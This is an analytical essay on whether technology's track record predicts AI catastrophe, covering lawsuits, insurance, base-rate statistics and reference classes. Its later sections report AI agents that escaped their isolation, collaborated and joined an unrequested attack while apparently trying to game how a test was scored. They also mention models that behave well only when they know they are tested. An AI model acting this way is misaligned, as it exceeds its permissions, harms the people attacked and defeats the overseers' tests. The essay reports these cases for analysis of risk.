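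*Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, an essay from If Anyone Builds It, argues that cutting corners often helps a company compete. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing's managers played down the flaws in the 737 MAX, yet both companies are still giants. The essay adds that xAI won an American defence contract in July 2025, around the time its chatbot Grok was calling itself Adolf Hitler. These examples show that a company can survive a scandal, but not that it profits from the misconduct, since Volkswagen's scandal cost it more than €30 billion and Boeing lost heavily too. The xAI case is more worrying, because a customer with an obvious interest in reliable software bought from the company anyway.

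### Staff as a check

Employees have some power over a company because they see dangers before customers or courts do and are expensive to replace. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers accused the company of putting corporate interests before safety.

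According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), the three researchers OpenAI fired had played a key role in investigating the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which revealed how large the attack had been. He said managers told him, without giving details, that he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had implied that he leaked its intellectual property, which he denied.

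OpenAI gave a different account in a statement reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Its research leaders said an investigation had found clear violations of the rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. They added that the company was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

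Nobody outside OpenAI can yet tell which account is right. Wang wrote that the message to the remaining employees was that raising concerns or working closely with outside groups could get them fired. If they believe her, they may warn OpenAI less often, even if it dismissed the three for good reason.

### Lawsuits

The law can make a company pay for harm even when customers don't punish it. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* lists suits over harm to users, including one by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025. It also lists suits over harm to people other than the user. In one, the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT enabled the attack. In another, a man says it helped his wife plan to poison him, although prosecutors dropped the criminal case against her for lack of evidence.

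A Connecticut case involves both sorts of victim. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. Adams's estate sued OpenAI in a California state court, and Soelberg's estate sued in a federal one. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the second suit as a duplicate of the first. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT caused the harm to Adams is a different question from whether it caused the harm to Soelberg. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether OpenAI was to blame.

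Proving causation will be the hard part for the families. In the Raine case, OpenAI has denied responsibility and pointed to the boy's "misuse" of the product. But the families have better evidence than most victims of tobacco or lead, because chat histories record what the product wrote to the user and when. A 1996 law has also broadly protected American websites from liability for what other people post on them. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report, cites a Moody's analysis that this protection may help AI companies less, because their products contribute to the content.

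The suits may already have had some effect. Babel's *Матір загиблої дівчини подала до суду на OpenAI*, a Ukrainian report on another family's suit, says OpenAI introduced parental controls after earlier scandals, and later a feature that can contact another person if a user reports suicidal intentions. Some of these features are only for adults who have agreed to them in advance. Responding to a suit over a Colorado man's death, described in CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges*, OpenAI said it had kept improving ChatGPT's responses to distress with clinicians' help. Bad publicity arrived at the same time as the legal claims, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

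The largest developers can afford to pay for a great deal of harm. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion. The chemical company in the earlier example needed only $4.4 billion in assets to have enough reason to buy a precaution against a $10 billion accident. By that measure, Anthropic could be held to account for accidents far larger than any AI has yet caused. But it has also promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, so in a bankruptcy the victims would compete with its suppliers for payment. The judgment-proof problem would still apply to any harm larger than its assets.

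### Insurance

Insurers do not yet offer AI developers much cover. Specialists in AI risks told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest companies are building up potential liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, though these specialists sell cover and so have an interest in a high estimate. Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models covers up to $50 million, less than 0.05% of the money Anthropic holds. The head of one AI insurer said that the biggest developers are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". According to CBS News, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may not be able to insure itself adequately.

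Other insurers are withdrawing from the risk. According to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*, the body that drafts standard American policies published optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Under the broadest, a business's general liability policy no longer covers injury, property damage or advertising claims arising from generative AI. The insurer Berkley has an "absolute" exclusion for any claim attributable to anyone's use or development of AI. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that similar terms will spread to the policies that protect directors and professionals. Leading cyber insurers, by contrast, now state that they cover security failures caused by AI, though often with low limits. Their policies may still not pay if a company's own AI agent deletes its data, because there was no intruder.

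These exclusions could make AI safer, because a hospital that can't insure itself against a chatbot's mistakes has to pay for them itself and so has a stronger reason to demand a reliable chatbot or not use one. But the exclusions affect the developer only through its sales, and a bystander who is harmed may be left with a claim against a small business that can't pay.

Even a small policy can be useful if the insurer examines the product first. Hindustan Times notes that insurers often test AI systems in simulations before covering them, which amounts to an audit. Some people in the industry want the US government to cover the largest losses. That would help victims, but unless the government charged riskier companies more, it would weaken companies' incentive to prevent accidents, as the 1957 cap on nuclear liability did.

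### Fines, audits and a voluntary accord

A regulator can act before anyone has been hurt. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. A company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined $1.5 billion. A fine that large makes it worth writing the required safety documents and running the required tests, but the maximum does not rise with the damage a breach might do. From December 2026 a revised EU directive will also treat software as a product, so people injured by a defective AI system will not have to prove that its maker was negligent.

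Audits, which Illinois has written into law, address another problem, the lack of reliable information about what happens inside AI companies. METR and Redwood's findings at OpenAI suggest that outsiders can find faults a developer has missed. But an audit is unlikely to change much if the company can ignore the results.

That is the main doubt about the accord that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic was still warning investors the following month that the rest of the industry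 might not adopt safety measures like its own.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a new White House task force on AI, has suggested that insurance could help enforce the accord. If staff reported a safety problem under the accord, he said, an insurer could in some circumstances refuse to cover the directors and officers, who might then have to pay claims themselves. This would put pressure on the people who make decisions, which Boeing's losses largely failed to do, but it would also give them a reason to prefer that staff not report problems.

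## What can be inferred from a record without a global catastrophe

Lawsuits and insurance can do little about a harm that would leave nobody to sue or to pay. For such a harm, supporters of the argument have to rely mostly on the record itself, which looks perfect because no technology has yet caused human extinction. How reassuring this is depends on how many technologies could have caused it and on what people believed about the risk before they looked at the record.

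### Estimating the risk of something that has never happened

If 81 inventions have caused no extinctions, the observed rate is zero, but few people would conclude that the next one is perfectly safe. Statisticians avoid that conclusion by starting from a prior, which describes how likely each possible rate seemed before anyone looked at the record.

The simplest priors work like imaginary cases added to the real ones. Laplace's rule, named after the French mathematician who used it to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success. After *n* real cases without a failure, the chance that the next one fails is

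1/(*n* + 2)

Freitas-Groff used the Jeffreys prior, written Beta(0.5, 0.5), which adds only half a failure and half a success. It gives

0.5/(*n* + 1)

In general, a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior adds *a* imaginary failures and *b* imaginary successes to the record, so after *n* cases without a failure, the estimated probability of failure is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*). The numerator comes entirely from the prior, and a clean record lowers the estimate only by increasing the denominator.

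Freitas-Groff searched a timeline of historic inventions for threatening ones, and his results imply that he found 81. Merging similar inventions left nine categories. He also calculated what share of today's emerging technologies come with plausible claims of extinction risk and applied that share to the past, which implies about seven threatening inventions. These counts produce his range of 0.61 to 6.33 per cent.

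| | 81 inventions | 9 categories | About 7 inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from the Jeffreys prior | 0.61% | 5.0% | 6.3% |
| Estimate from Laplace's rule | 1.2% | 9.1% | 11.2% |
| Estimate from a prior of 1 failure and 999 successes | 0.09% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| True rate that would leave a 1% chance of a clean record | 5.5% | 40.1% | 48.7% |

Choosing Laplace's rule instead of the Jeffreys prior nearly doubles the estimate, and counting categories instead of inventions multiplies it by about eight. Someone who was confident that the risk was one in a thousand would hardly change their estimate after 81 cases without a global catastrophe.

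The bottom row does not depend on a prior. If each threatening invention had a 5.5 per cent chance of causing extinction, humanity would have had a 1 per cent chance of surviving 81 of them. A much higher rate is hard to believe if 81 is the right count. With only nine cases, even a rate of 40 per cent would leave the same 1 per cent chance of survival.

The record is therefore good evidence against the gloomiest views, but weak evidence for distinguishing between small risks. A run of 81 inventions without a global catastrophe is almost certain if the risk per invention is one in a million, and has a 44 per cent chance if the risk is 1 per cent, so it should only slightly more than double the odds in favour of the smaller risk. Ruling out a risk of one in a thousand with the same confidence as in the table would take about 4,600 inventions without a catastrophe, and there have been far fewer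 threatening inventions than that.

The blogger Scott Alexander discussed this kind of reasoning in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a 2023 reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen had argued that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, that extinction from AI was one distant possibility among many, and that humanity should go ahead. Alexander answered that not knowing what will happen is no reason to expect it to go well. He also considered a defence of Cowen, that none of the hundred major inventions since agriculture has killed everyone, so the base rate is about zero. For a hundred cases, the two formulas give 0.5 and 1 per cent, which are low figures, though few people would board an aeroplane with a 0.5 per cent chance of crashing.

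### Which inventions belong in the count

Both formulas treat every invention as equally likely to cause a global catastrophe. But probably no invention before 1945 could have killed everyone. If only five inventions have ever had that power, the Jeffreys prior gives 8.3 per cent and Laplace's rule 14.3 per cent.

Some technologies that have not caused a global catastrophe could also still cause one. Freitas-Groff's range is for extinction within fifty years of an invention. Nuclear weapons passed that mark in 1995, but they could still cause a catastrophe. His figures for extinction within ten years, which apparently let him include more recent inventions, range from 0.54 to 5.91 per cent.

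Freitas-Groff suspects that his estimates are too high and suggests treating them as something like an upper bound. They start from an even chance of extinction and ignore everything else people know, including that humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years. An even chance is a strange starting point, since hardly anyone would have given a newly invented machine a 50 per cent chance of ending humanity. Humanity's long survival is less relevant. It is good evidence about asteroids and volcanoes, which threatened people throughout that time, but nuclear weapons have existed for only about eighty years.

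### When only survivors can read the record

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that the past looks safer than it was, because an extinction would leave nobody to record it. In their example, an enormous volcanic eruption has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a given period, and people have a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. If people always survive when there is no eruption, survivors have only about a 9 per cent chance of finding one in their past.

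Suppose eruptions happen on 500 of a thousand planets like Earth, and people survive on only 50 of those 500 but on all the planets without an eruption. Of the 550 planets still inhabited, 50, or 9 per cent, have an eruption in their past. Scientists on these planets who took 9 per cent as the true rate of eruptions would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5, since the true rate is 50 per cent.

This error is larger for deadlier events. If nobody ever survived an eruption, every inhabited planet would have a record without eruptions, whether they were common or rare. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the historical record should give people no confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone.

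Physicists argued that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays have been striking the Earth with more energy than any collider for about 4.5 billion years without destroying it. Critics object that nobody could have observed any other outcome. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom later avoided this problem by using the ages of planets. If such disasters were common, most observers should live on planets that formed early, yet the Earth formed fairly late. From this, they estimated that the rate of these disasters is below one in a billion per year.

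Ćirković and colleagues are mainly concerned with natural hazards, but the same reasoning seems to apply to inventions. The problem would be even harder to correct for there, because nobody has found another civilisation whose inventions could serve as a check.

Thomas (2024) seriously challenges this reasoning in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, arguing that the historical frequency of disasters is a reliable guide to the true rate. Thomas accepts that the survivors of a dangerous world will usually have seen fewer disasters than the true rate would suggest. But a dangerous world is also less likely to have survivors, so being alive after a long time is evidence that the world is fairly safe. Thomas argues that the two effects cancel out.

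He asks the reader to imagine a Martian who has watched Earth for many generations and faces no danger from its volcanoes. If she sees no fatal eruptions, she should conclude that they are rare. Someone on Earth with the same information should agree, even though he could not have lived to see a fatal eruption. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a 2022 post by the Effective Altruism Forum user tobycrisford, makes a similar point with a planet where a catastrophe may change the colour of the sky. People who still have a blue sky will on average have had fewer catastrophes than the true rate implies. But if they already know how many catastrophes there were, the colour of the sky gives them no further information about the risk.

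Thomas argues that the length of time people have survived is informative in the way that the size of the holes in a fishing net can be. An opponent might compare humanity to someone whose net has six-inch holes, who can't infer from catching no small fish how many there are. Thomas replies that it depends on why the holes are so large. If somebody made the net to catch every fish in that pond, the size of the holes suggests that there are no small ones.

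The dispute greatly affects what people can learn from past inventions. Suppose each threatening invention carries either a 5 per cent or a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction, and someone considers the two figures equally likely. The chance of surviving 81 such inventions is 1.6 per cent at the higher risk and 92 per cent at the lower one. If survival counts as evidence, the probability that the higher risk is correct falls from 50 per cent to 1.7 per cent; otherwise it stays at 50 per cent.

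Thomas's argument seems stronger. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but he still has good reason to think that they missed on purpose. Philosophers disagree about how to treat one's own existence as evidence in general, so the question is still open. But even if Thomas is right, his argument only restores the supporters' original estimates, from about 0.6 per cent upwards.

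### Choosing examples that turned out well

Critics of Andreessen and LeCun have raised the simpler objection of survivorship bias. They say both men compared AI only with technologies that turned out well, which assumes what the comparison is supposed to prove.

Anyone can correct for a speaker's selective examples by consulting a fuller list, as researchers did when they followed up every new drug. But even a complete list could not include a technology that had killed everyone, because no one would be left to compile it.

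The charge is fair against LeCun, whose examples omit the warnings that came true. It is weaker against Andreessen, who claimed only that the benefits of most technologies exceed the harms. He gave no count to support this, but his claim is about technology as a whole, and the growth of incomes since the Industrial Revolution is decent evidence for it.

Survivorship bias in this sense also can't explain the absence of extinctions. Adding airships, leaded petrol and asbestos to the list makes technology look worse under the net-harm standard but adds no extinctions.

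*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that any sample of past predictions of human extinction contains only wrong ones, because nobody would have survived to credit a correct one. If survival is evidence, failed predictions should still count somewhat against new ones, but how much depends on what the person predicted. Someone who said in 1950 that nuclear war would certainly kill everyone by 2000 was wrong, but someone who put the chance at 10 per cent may have been right.

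### Care or luck

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn many white and grey balls but no black one so far. They can't put a ball back, because nobody knows how to uninvent a technology.

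Bostrom thinks this good record is mostly luck. Nuclear bombs need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are so hard to make that few groups other than governments could do it. Nobody chose this fact of physics, and scientists had no way of knowing it in advance. If there had been an easy way to make a bomb from ordinary materials, a single angry person could have destroyed a city. It was similarly lucky that the chemical industry adopted chlorine compounds rather than bromine ones, which are far more destructive.

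If people avoided disaster by being careful, they can be careful with AI too, but if they were lucky, the past gives much less reason to expect the same result with a more dangerous technology.

Nuclear weapons scientists have made both correct and incorrect predictions about their tests. Before the first test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project calculated whether a nuclear explosion could set the atmosphere on fire, and correctly concluded that it could not. In 1954, American weapons designers expected a test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew later died. Experts had calculated carefully in both cases, and it was fortunate that they got the more important one right.

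Close calls can help show whether people avoided catastrophe through care or luck, since careful people should have fewer of them. But close calls are often ambiguous. When a bomber broke up over North Carolina in 1961, one switch prevented a nuclear explosion. This could be taken as evidence that the safety system worked, or that only one part of it did.

The urn metaphor is also misleading in some respects, because people don't draw inventions blindly. They can study a technology before building it, develop some things before others, and use one invention to protect themselves from another, as they might use a new vaccine against an engineered disease. The metaphor shows that a long run of white and grey balls doesn't prove the urn has no black ones, but it isn't evidence that the urn contains any.

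### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Much of commercial technology's good safety record comes from people correcting mistakes. Engineers made boilers, aeroplanes and car engines safer by studying the ones that exploded, crashed or caught fire. This works only if people survive the failure, find out what caused it and can try again.

A record of eventual safety doesn't show how often technologies were dangerous at first. Suppose 30 of 100 technologies start with one dangerous fault each, and their makers later fix all 30 faults. Someone looking back would report that all 100 turned out safe. But for a technology whose first serious fault would kill everyone, the relevant figure is the 30 per cent that started out dangerous.

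The American drug approvals show the same gap, with 71 safety events but only three withdrawals among 222 drugs. If nobody had been able to act on a new warning, the number of safety events would be a better measure than the number of withdrawals of how often testing had missed something important. Most of these risks were nothing like a global catastrophe.

Shah's expectation that small failures will come first is supporters' best answer, and the companies' response to the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 is partly evidence for it. The answer works as long as the small failures have the same causes as the large one. A system that behaved badly only once people could no longer correct it would produce no small failures they could learn from.

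### Staking everything on one bet

Alexander also argues for caution while accepting that technology has a good record. He thinks science and technology are excellent bets, but that nobody should stake everything even on an excellent bet.

His example is a gambler who starts with $1,000 and calls a coin toss correctly 75 per cent of the time. She wins as much as she staked if she is right and loses the stake if she is wrong, so each dollar she bets returns $1.50 on average. If she stakes everything ten times in a row, she has a 5.6 per cent chance (0.75 to the power of ten) of finishing with $1,024,000, and otherwise she finishes with nothing. Her average result is about $57,700, but all of it comes from the case in which she wins every toss.

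If she stakes half her money each time, her most likely result is eight wins and two losses, which leaves her with about $6,400. Even ten losses in a row would leave her with about a dollar. Half is the right stake under the Kelly criterion, a rule for making money grow as fast as possible over a long series of bets.

Alexander compares ordinary technologies to the smaller bets. Leaded petrol and CFCs were bad losses, but society mostly recovered and went on to benefit from other inventions. He likens a technology that could kill everyone to betting all the money, when earlier winnings offer no protection against a loss.

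A rational gambler need not follow the Kelly criterion. One who valued every extra dollar equally should stake everything on each favorable bet, because that gives the highest average winnings. But few people would want to gamble the whole human race this way, and Alexander's point doesn't depend on the exact stake.

A stronger objection is that AI isn't a single bet. Developers build one system after another and can stop if the results look bad, which is closer to staking a little at a time. This describes most AI so far, but the objection fails if one of those steps is irreversible and nobody recognises this beforehand. Giving up AI would also do harm, since people would go on dying from diseases it might have helped to cure, and might face other catastrophes without its help. Alexander agrees that a world that never tried to build AI would be depressing.

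The argument also depends on how likely disaster is. Alexander imagines ten technologies like AI, each with an even chance of killing everyone. Humanity would survive all ten only once in 1,024 times. If the risk from each were one in a million, humanity would have a 99.999 per cent chance of surviving. Freitas-Groff's range runs from 0.61 to 6.33 per cent per technology. The chance of surviving all ten would be 94 per cent at the low end and 52 per cent at the high end.

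## Other comparisons that could be used for AI

The estimates from past inventions treat AI as one more invention. AI is also a commercial product, a kind of software, something experts have warned could kill everyone, and perhaps the arrival of a new kind of intelligent being. Each description puts AI in a different reference class, and these classes have very different records.

### The reference class problem

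A 60-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons wants to know his chance of living to 80. A statistician could give him one rate for men of his age, a lower one for smokers and a higher one for runners. All three rates may be accurate, but he would still have to decide which one to use. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. For advanced AI, the narrowest class has no past cases, so a forecaster has to pick a broader one and defend the choice.

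Alan Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that the reference class problem affects all the main interpretations of probability, including the one that treats it as a degree of belief. Many philosophers had thought it affected only those who define probability as a frequency. If Hájek is right, someone who calls their estimate for AI a personal judgement still has to decide which similarities matter. Hájek himself makes every probability conditional on a description, so AI has one risk as a commercial product and another as a new intelligent being, and neither is the single true figure. But a person who has to act on an estimate still needs to choose between them.

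### Averaging many comparisons

In 2023 Freitas-Groff tried to make the choice of reference class less arbitrary by averaging across many of them. He asked how likely superhuman AI is to cause human extinction, and what share of the resources people now have it might come to control. Within each class he gathered several figures and gave less weight to near-duplicates. In the overall average he gave the most weight to newly dominant species, the next most to other alleged extinction threats, and much less to the rest.

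The table shows his estimates of the chance of extinction within fifty years.

| Comparison | Lowest and highest estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | 0 to 67% | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Other alleged extinction threats | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Past inventions | 0.6 to 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Product defects | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.06% |
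| Existing AI systems | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| All classes, weighted | | 3.8% | 0.03% |

The first row covers what happens to other species when a more capable one appears. About half of all megafauna (very large animal) species died out after humans reached them. The Americas and Australia, where people arrived suddenly, lost 62 to 80 per cent, but Africa and Eurasia lost only 11 to 26 per cent. Freitas-Groff sees this difference as a rough parallel to the worry that AI might advance too quickly for people to adapt. He also included invasive mammals. Each predator that people introduced to an island raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced plant-eaters had no effect.

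Other human species might be a closer comparison, as a reader of Freitas-Groff's online summary suggested. Freitas-Groff replied that *Homo sapiens* may have driven one of roughly 18 such species, the Neanderthals, to extinction, and that climate change seemed to explain most of the other losses. That would be an extinction rate of about 6 per cent, but he thought the evidence was too unclear to include.

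The second row covers dangers such as asteroids, exploding stars and biological attacks, for which researchers have some data or physical theory. Freitas-Groff expects these figures to be too low for AI, because killing everyone by accident is very hard and a system pursuing a goal might do it more easily.

His estimates from existing AI systems are the weakest. He extrapolated from a database of no more than a few dozen incidents in which AI systems had killed people to an incident that kills eight billion. None of the statistical curves he tried fitted the data properly. The row also contains a mistake, because its average is higher than its maximum. He seems to have repeated the ten-year maximum in place of the fifty-year one, which would be about 0.5 per cent based on his highest annual rate.

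To estimate AI's control of resources, he added governments and companies, which combine many minds and so are in some ways more intelligent than any one person. American government spending equals about 44 per cent of the country's income, and companies hold about 54 per cent of the world's assets. Combining this class with others, he estimated that AI might control between 5 and 60 per cent of resources, with means of about 16 to 26 per cent. He was surprised by how far this exceeded his figures for extinction. But he noted that people would not necessarily lose their autonomy, because they might still decide what the AI does with the resources.

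### Which choices drive the range

Freitas-Groff puts the overall probability of extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. He doesn't explain how he arrived at either figure, but his tables show which decisions matter most.

The estimate depends heavily on the type of average used. The arithmetic mean across all classes is about 116 times the geometric mean. If one comparison suggests a risk of 10 per cent and another 0.001 per cent, their arithmetic mean is about 5 per cent, because the larger figure makes up almost all of the sum, but their geometric mean is 0.1 per cent. The arithmetic mean suits someone who thinks one of the comparisons is right but doesn't know which, while the geometric mean suits someone who sees them as noisy measurements of the same quantity and doesn't want one extreme figure to decide the result.

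The choice of reference class matters even more. With the arithmetic mean, the species comparison gives a risk over 1,200 times the risk given by the comparison with other alleged threats.

Each class involves further choices. If humans are the only relevant example of a newly dominant species, the figure for megafauna is 50 per cent. Freitas-Groff also divided this by the eight species of great ape, since the other seven haven't caused extinctions, which gives 6.25 per cent. Dividing it by 450 primate species gives 0.11 per cent. All three figures come from the same extinctions and differ only in which animals count as intelligent.

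He also had to decide how fast AI would act. Humans took thousands of years to wipe out the megafauna, so an AI working at a human pace would do almost nothing comparable in fifty years. If the right measure is computation, fifty years would be enough for AI to match all the thinking humans did over those thousands of years. He gave the two assumptions equal weight.

Freitas-Groff concluded that risks in the single digits or low double digits are consistent with history. An estimate well above 50 per cent has to rely almost entirely on what humans did to the megafauna. This is a fair criticism of people who say that history makes doom likely. But humans are the most intelligent species so far, so a critic can argue that they are the best comparison and that averaging them with gorillas hides the danger. His averages can't settle that dispute, because choosing the weights meant taking a side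 in it. In his reply to readers, he added that his final estimates were higher than these starting ones.

### AI as a normal technology

Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, describes the fundamental question as whether AI is normal. The best-known argument that it is normal is Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They mean that AI is like electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades and under human control. Their newsletter is now called *AI as Normal Technology*, and they plan to publish a book on the idea in 2027.

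"AI as Normal Technology" mainly argues that a better AI method changes little until companies build products with it and people reorganise their work around those products. Factories had electric power for nearly 40 years before it did much for productivity, because owners first had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. By August 2024, about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but its use accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

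"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that progress will be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly identifying cases that doctors had already spotted. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because it was too dangerous to let them learn through crashes.

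Narayanan and Kapoor also think people will keep control of AI by auditing it, monitoring it and limiting its access to other systems. They expect market forces to encourage this, since badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo had the best safety record and became the leader, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit failed partly because of accidents. But these are only a few companies, and regulators contributed to the outcome by suspending Cruise's permits. The example, like the record of airliners, therefore supports the case for commercial incentives backed by law.

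On misalignment, "AI as Normal Technology" gives the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with something important. The paper treats deception, where an AI system behaves well only until it has power, as an engineering problem that developers can study with AI's help. This is the weakest step in its argument, because passing a test is poor evidence that a system is safe if the system can tell it is being tested.

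Supporters of the argument from past technologies can use much of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, but they can't get a base rate from it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI risk has no useful reference class and that published probabilities are only personal judgements. They use history to predict how technology spreads, not to calculate how often it ends in disaster. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show this. But research could also show that the risk is high, and until it shows one or the other, anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention needs at least a rough estimate.

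### Long periods of harm from normal technologies

Some critics accept that AI resembles earlier technological revolutions and see the resemblance as a reason to worry. Farming eventually made civilisation possible, but skeletons suggest that many early farmers were shorter than the hunter-gatherers before them and had more disease and worse teeth. The critics estimate that ordinary people's health stayed worse for around ten thousand years. Early industrialisation was also bad for many who lived through it. In 1841, life expectancy at birth was about 26 years in crowded Liverpool, compared with 45 in mostly rural Surrey.

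Critics argue that how soon a technology benefits most people depends on the kind of change it brings. Vaccines and refrigerators did good almost immediately because they gave people something they needed. Farming and factories changed who produced what and who had power, so the powerful tended to benefit first. AI could bring both kinds of change, by finding new medicines and by weakening workers' bargaining position.

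Two revolutions are a very small sample, and the critics chose them because they fit the thesis. Electricity and the telephone brought most users benefits much sooner. Some of the blame is also misplaced, since large cities were unhealthy and children worked long before there were factories.

The reply is still a good objection to Andreessen's optimism, because a technology that passes the net-harm standard over two centuries can fail it for everyone alive when it arrived. It is much less relevant to extinction. Farming and industry never came close to killing everyone, so adding them to the record slightly lowers the estimated risk of extinction while raising the estimated chance of a bad few decades.

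### Whether "technology" is a useful class

Another objection is that technology's good record should not count in AI's favor at all, because "technology" is too broad a category. A plough, a hair clip, a glucose monitor and a computer virus have little in common except that people made them using knowledge of the world. AI could equally be called a weapon or an alien mind, and each label would lead to a different forecast. People who praise technology's record also tend to leave out chemical weapons, which most countries have banned without holding back progress.

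Defenders of the view that technology is usually good reply that it is a rule like "lying is usually wrong". They say both rules have exceptions, but people should demand strong evidence before making one, particularly if they tend to be too gloomy about new inventions. This is sensible, but it leaves open whether the evidence about AI is strong enough.

A second defence is that nobody has yet built the most advanced AI, so forecasters have to use a broad class with many examples. But more examples only help if they are relevant. A poll of 500 Germans would predict a German election better than a poll of a million French voters. Similarly, a broad class of technologies gives a precise base rate, but it may not apply to the most advanced AI.

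The two sides agree on more than this argument suggests. Like Alexander, some defenders of technology's record still think the risk from AI is far too high.

### Features said to set AI apart

People who reject the comparison with ordinary technology usually point out that AI pursues goals, can do many kinds of task, spreads quickly, and may help build its successors.

Unlike a boiler, an AI system that pursues goals may look for ways around its safety measures. METR's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face attack found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined in the attack. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that Astra carried out an attack nobody had asked for in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per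 cent for an earlier model. The testers had switched off OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks, so customers would not have faced the same risk.

These results undermine the idea that better models automatically stay within their instructions. They provide less evidence of a long-term plan to seize power. According to METR, the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, which is close to Shah's prediction that AI will cheat to get a good result. The evidence is therefore a reason to set the estimate for AI above the one for ordinary products, but a much weaker reason to raise it all the way to the figure for megafauna.

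Because AI can be used for many different tasks, its faults are harder to test for and, when many businesses rely on one model, harder to contain. In the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 test, AI has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games that people can solve. The best score rose from about 0.5 per cent in March 2026 to 62.7 per cent in September under the foundation's standard conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that such tests are limited evidence of how well AI does real work, where success is harder to measure.

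They also made a testable prediction that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI beat champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This weakens the prediction but doesn't refute it, because many people are happy to give to charity. Generality alone raises the risk only a little, since electricity is also general and has never come close to causing a global catastrophe.

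Evidence on how fast AI is spreading mostly favours the normal-technology view. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent over eight months. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier, but the share seeing any effect on profit had stayed at 37 per cent. Slow adoption gives people time to notice problems, so it lowers the estimate of harm from products in use.

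It gives no such protection against harm from models still in the laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's risks come mainly from its use and much less from its development. But the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 happened before any customer had the models.

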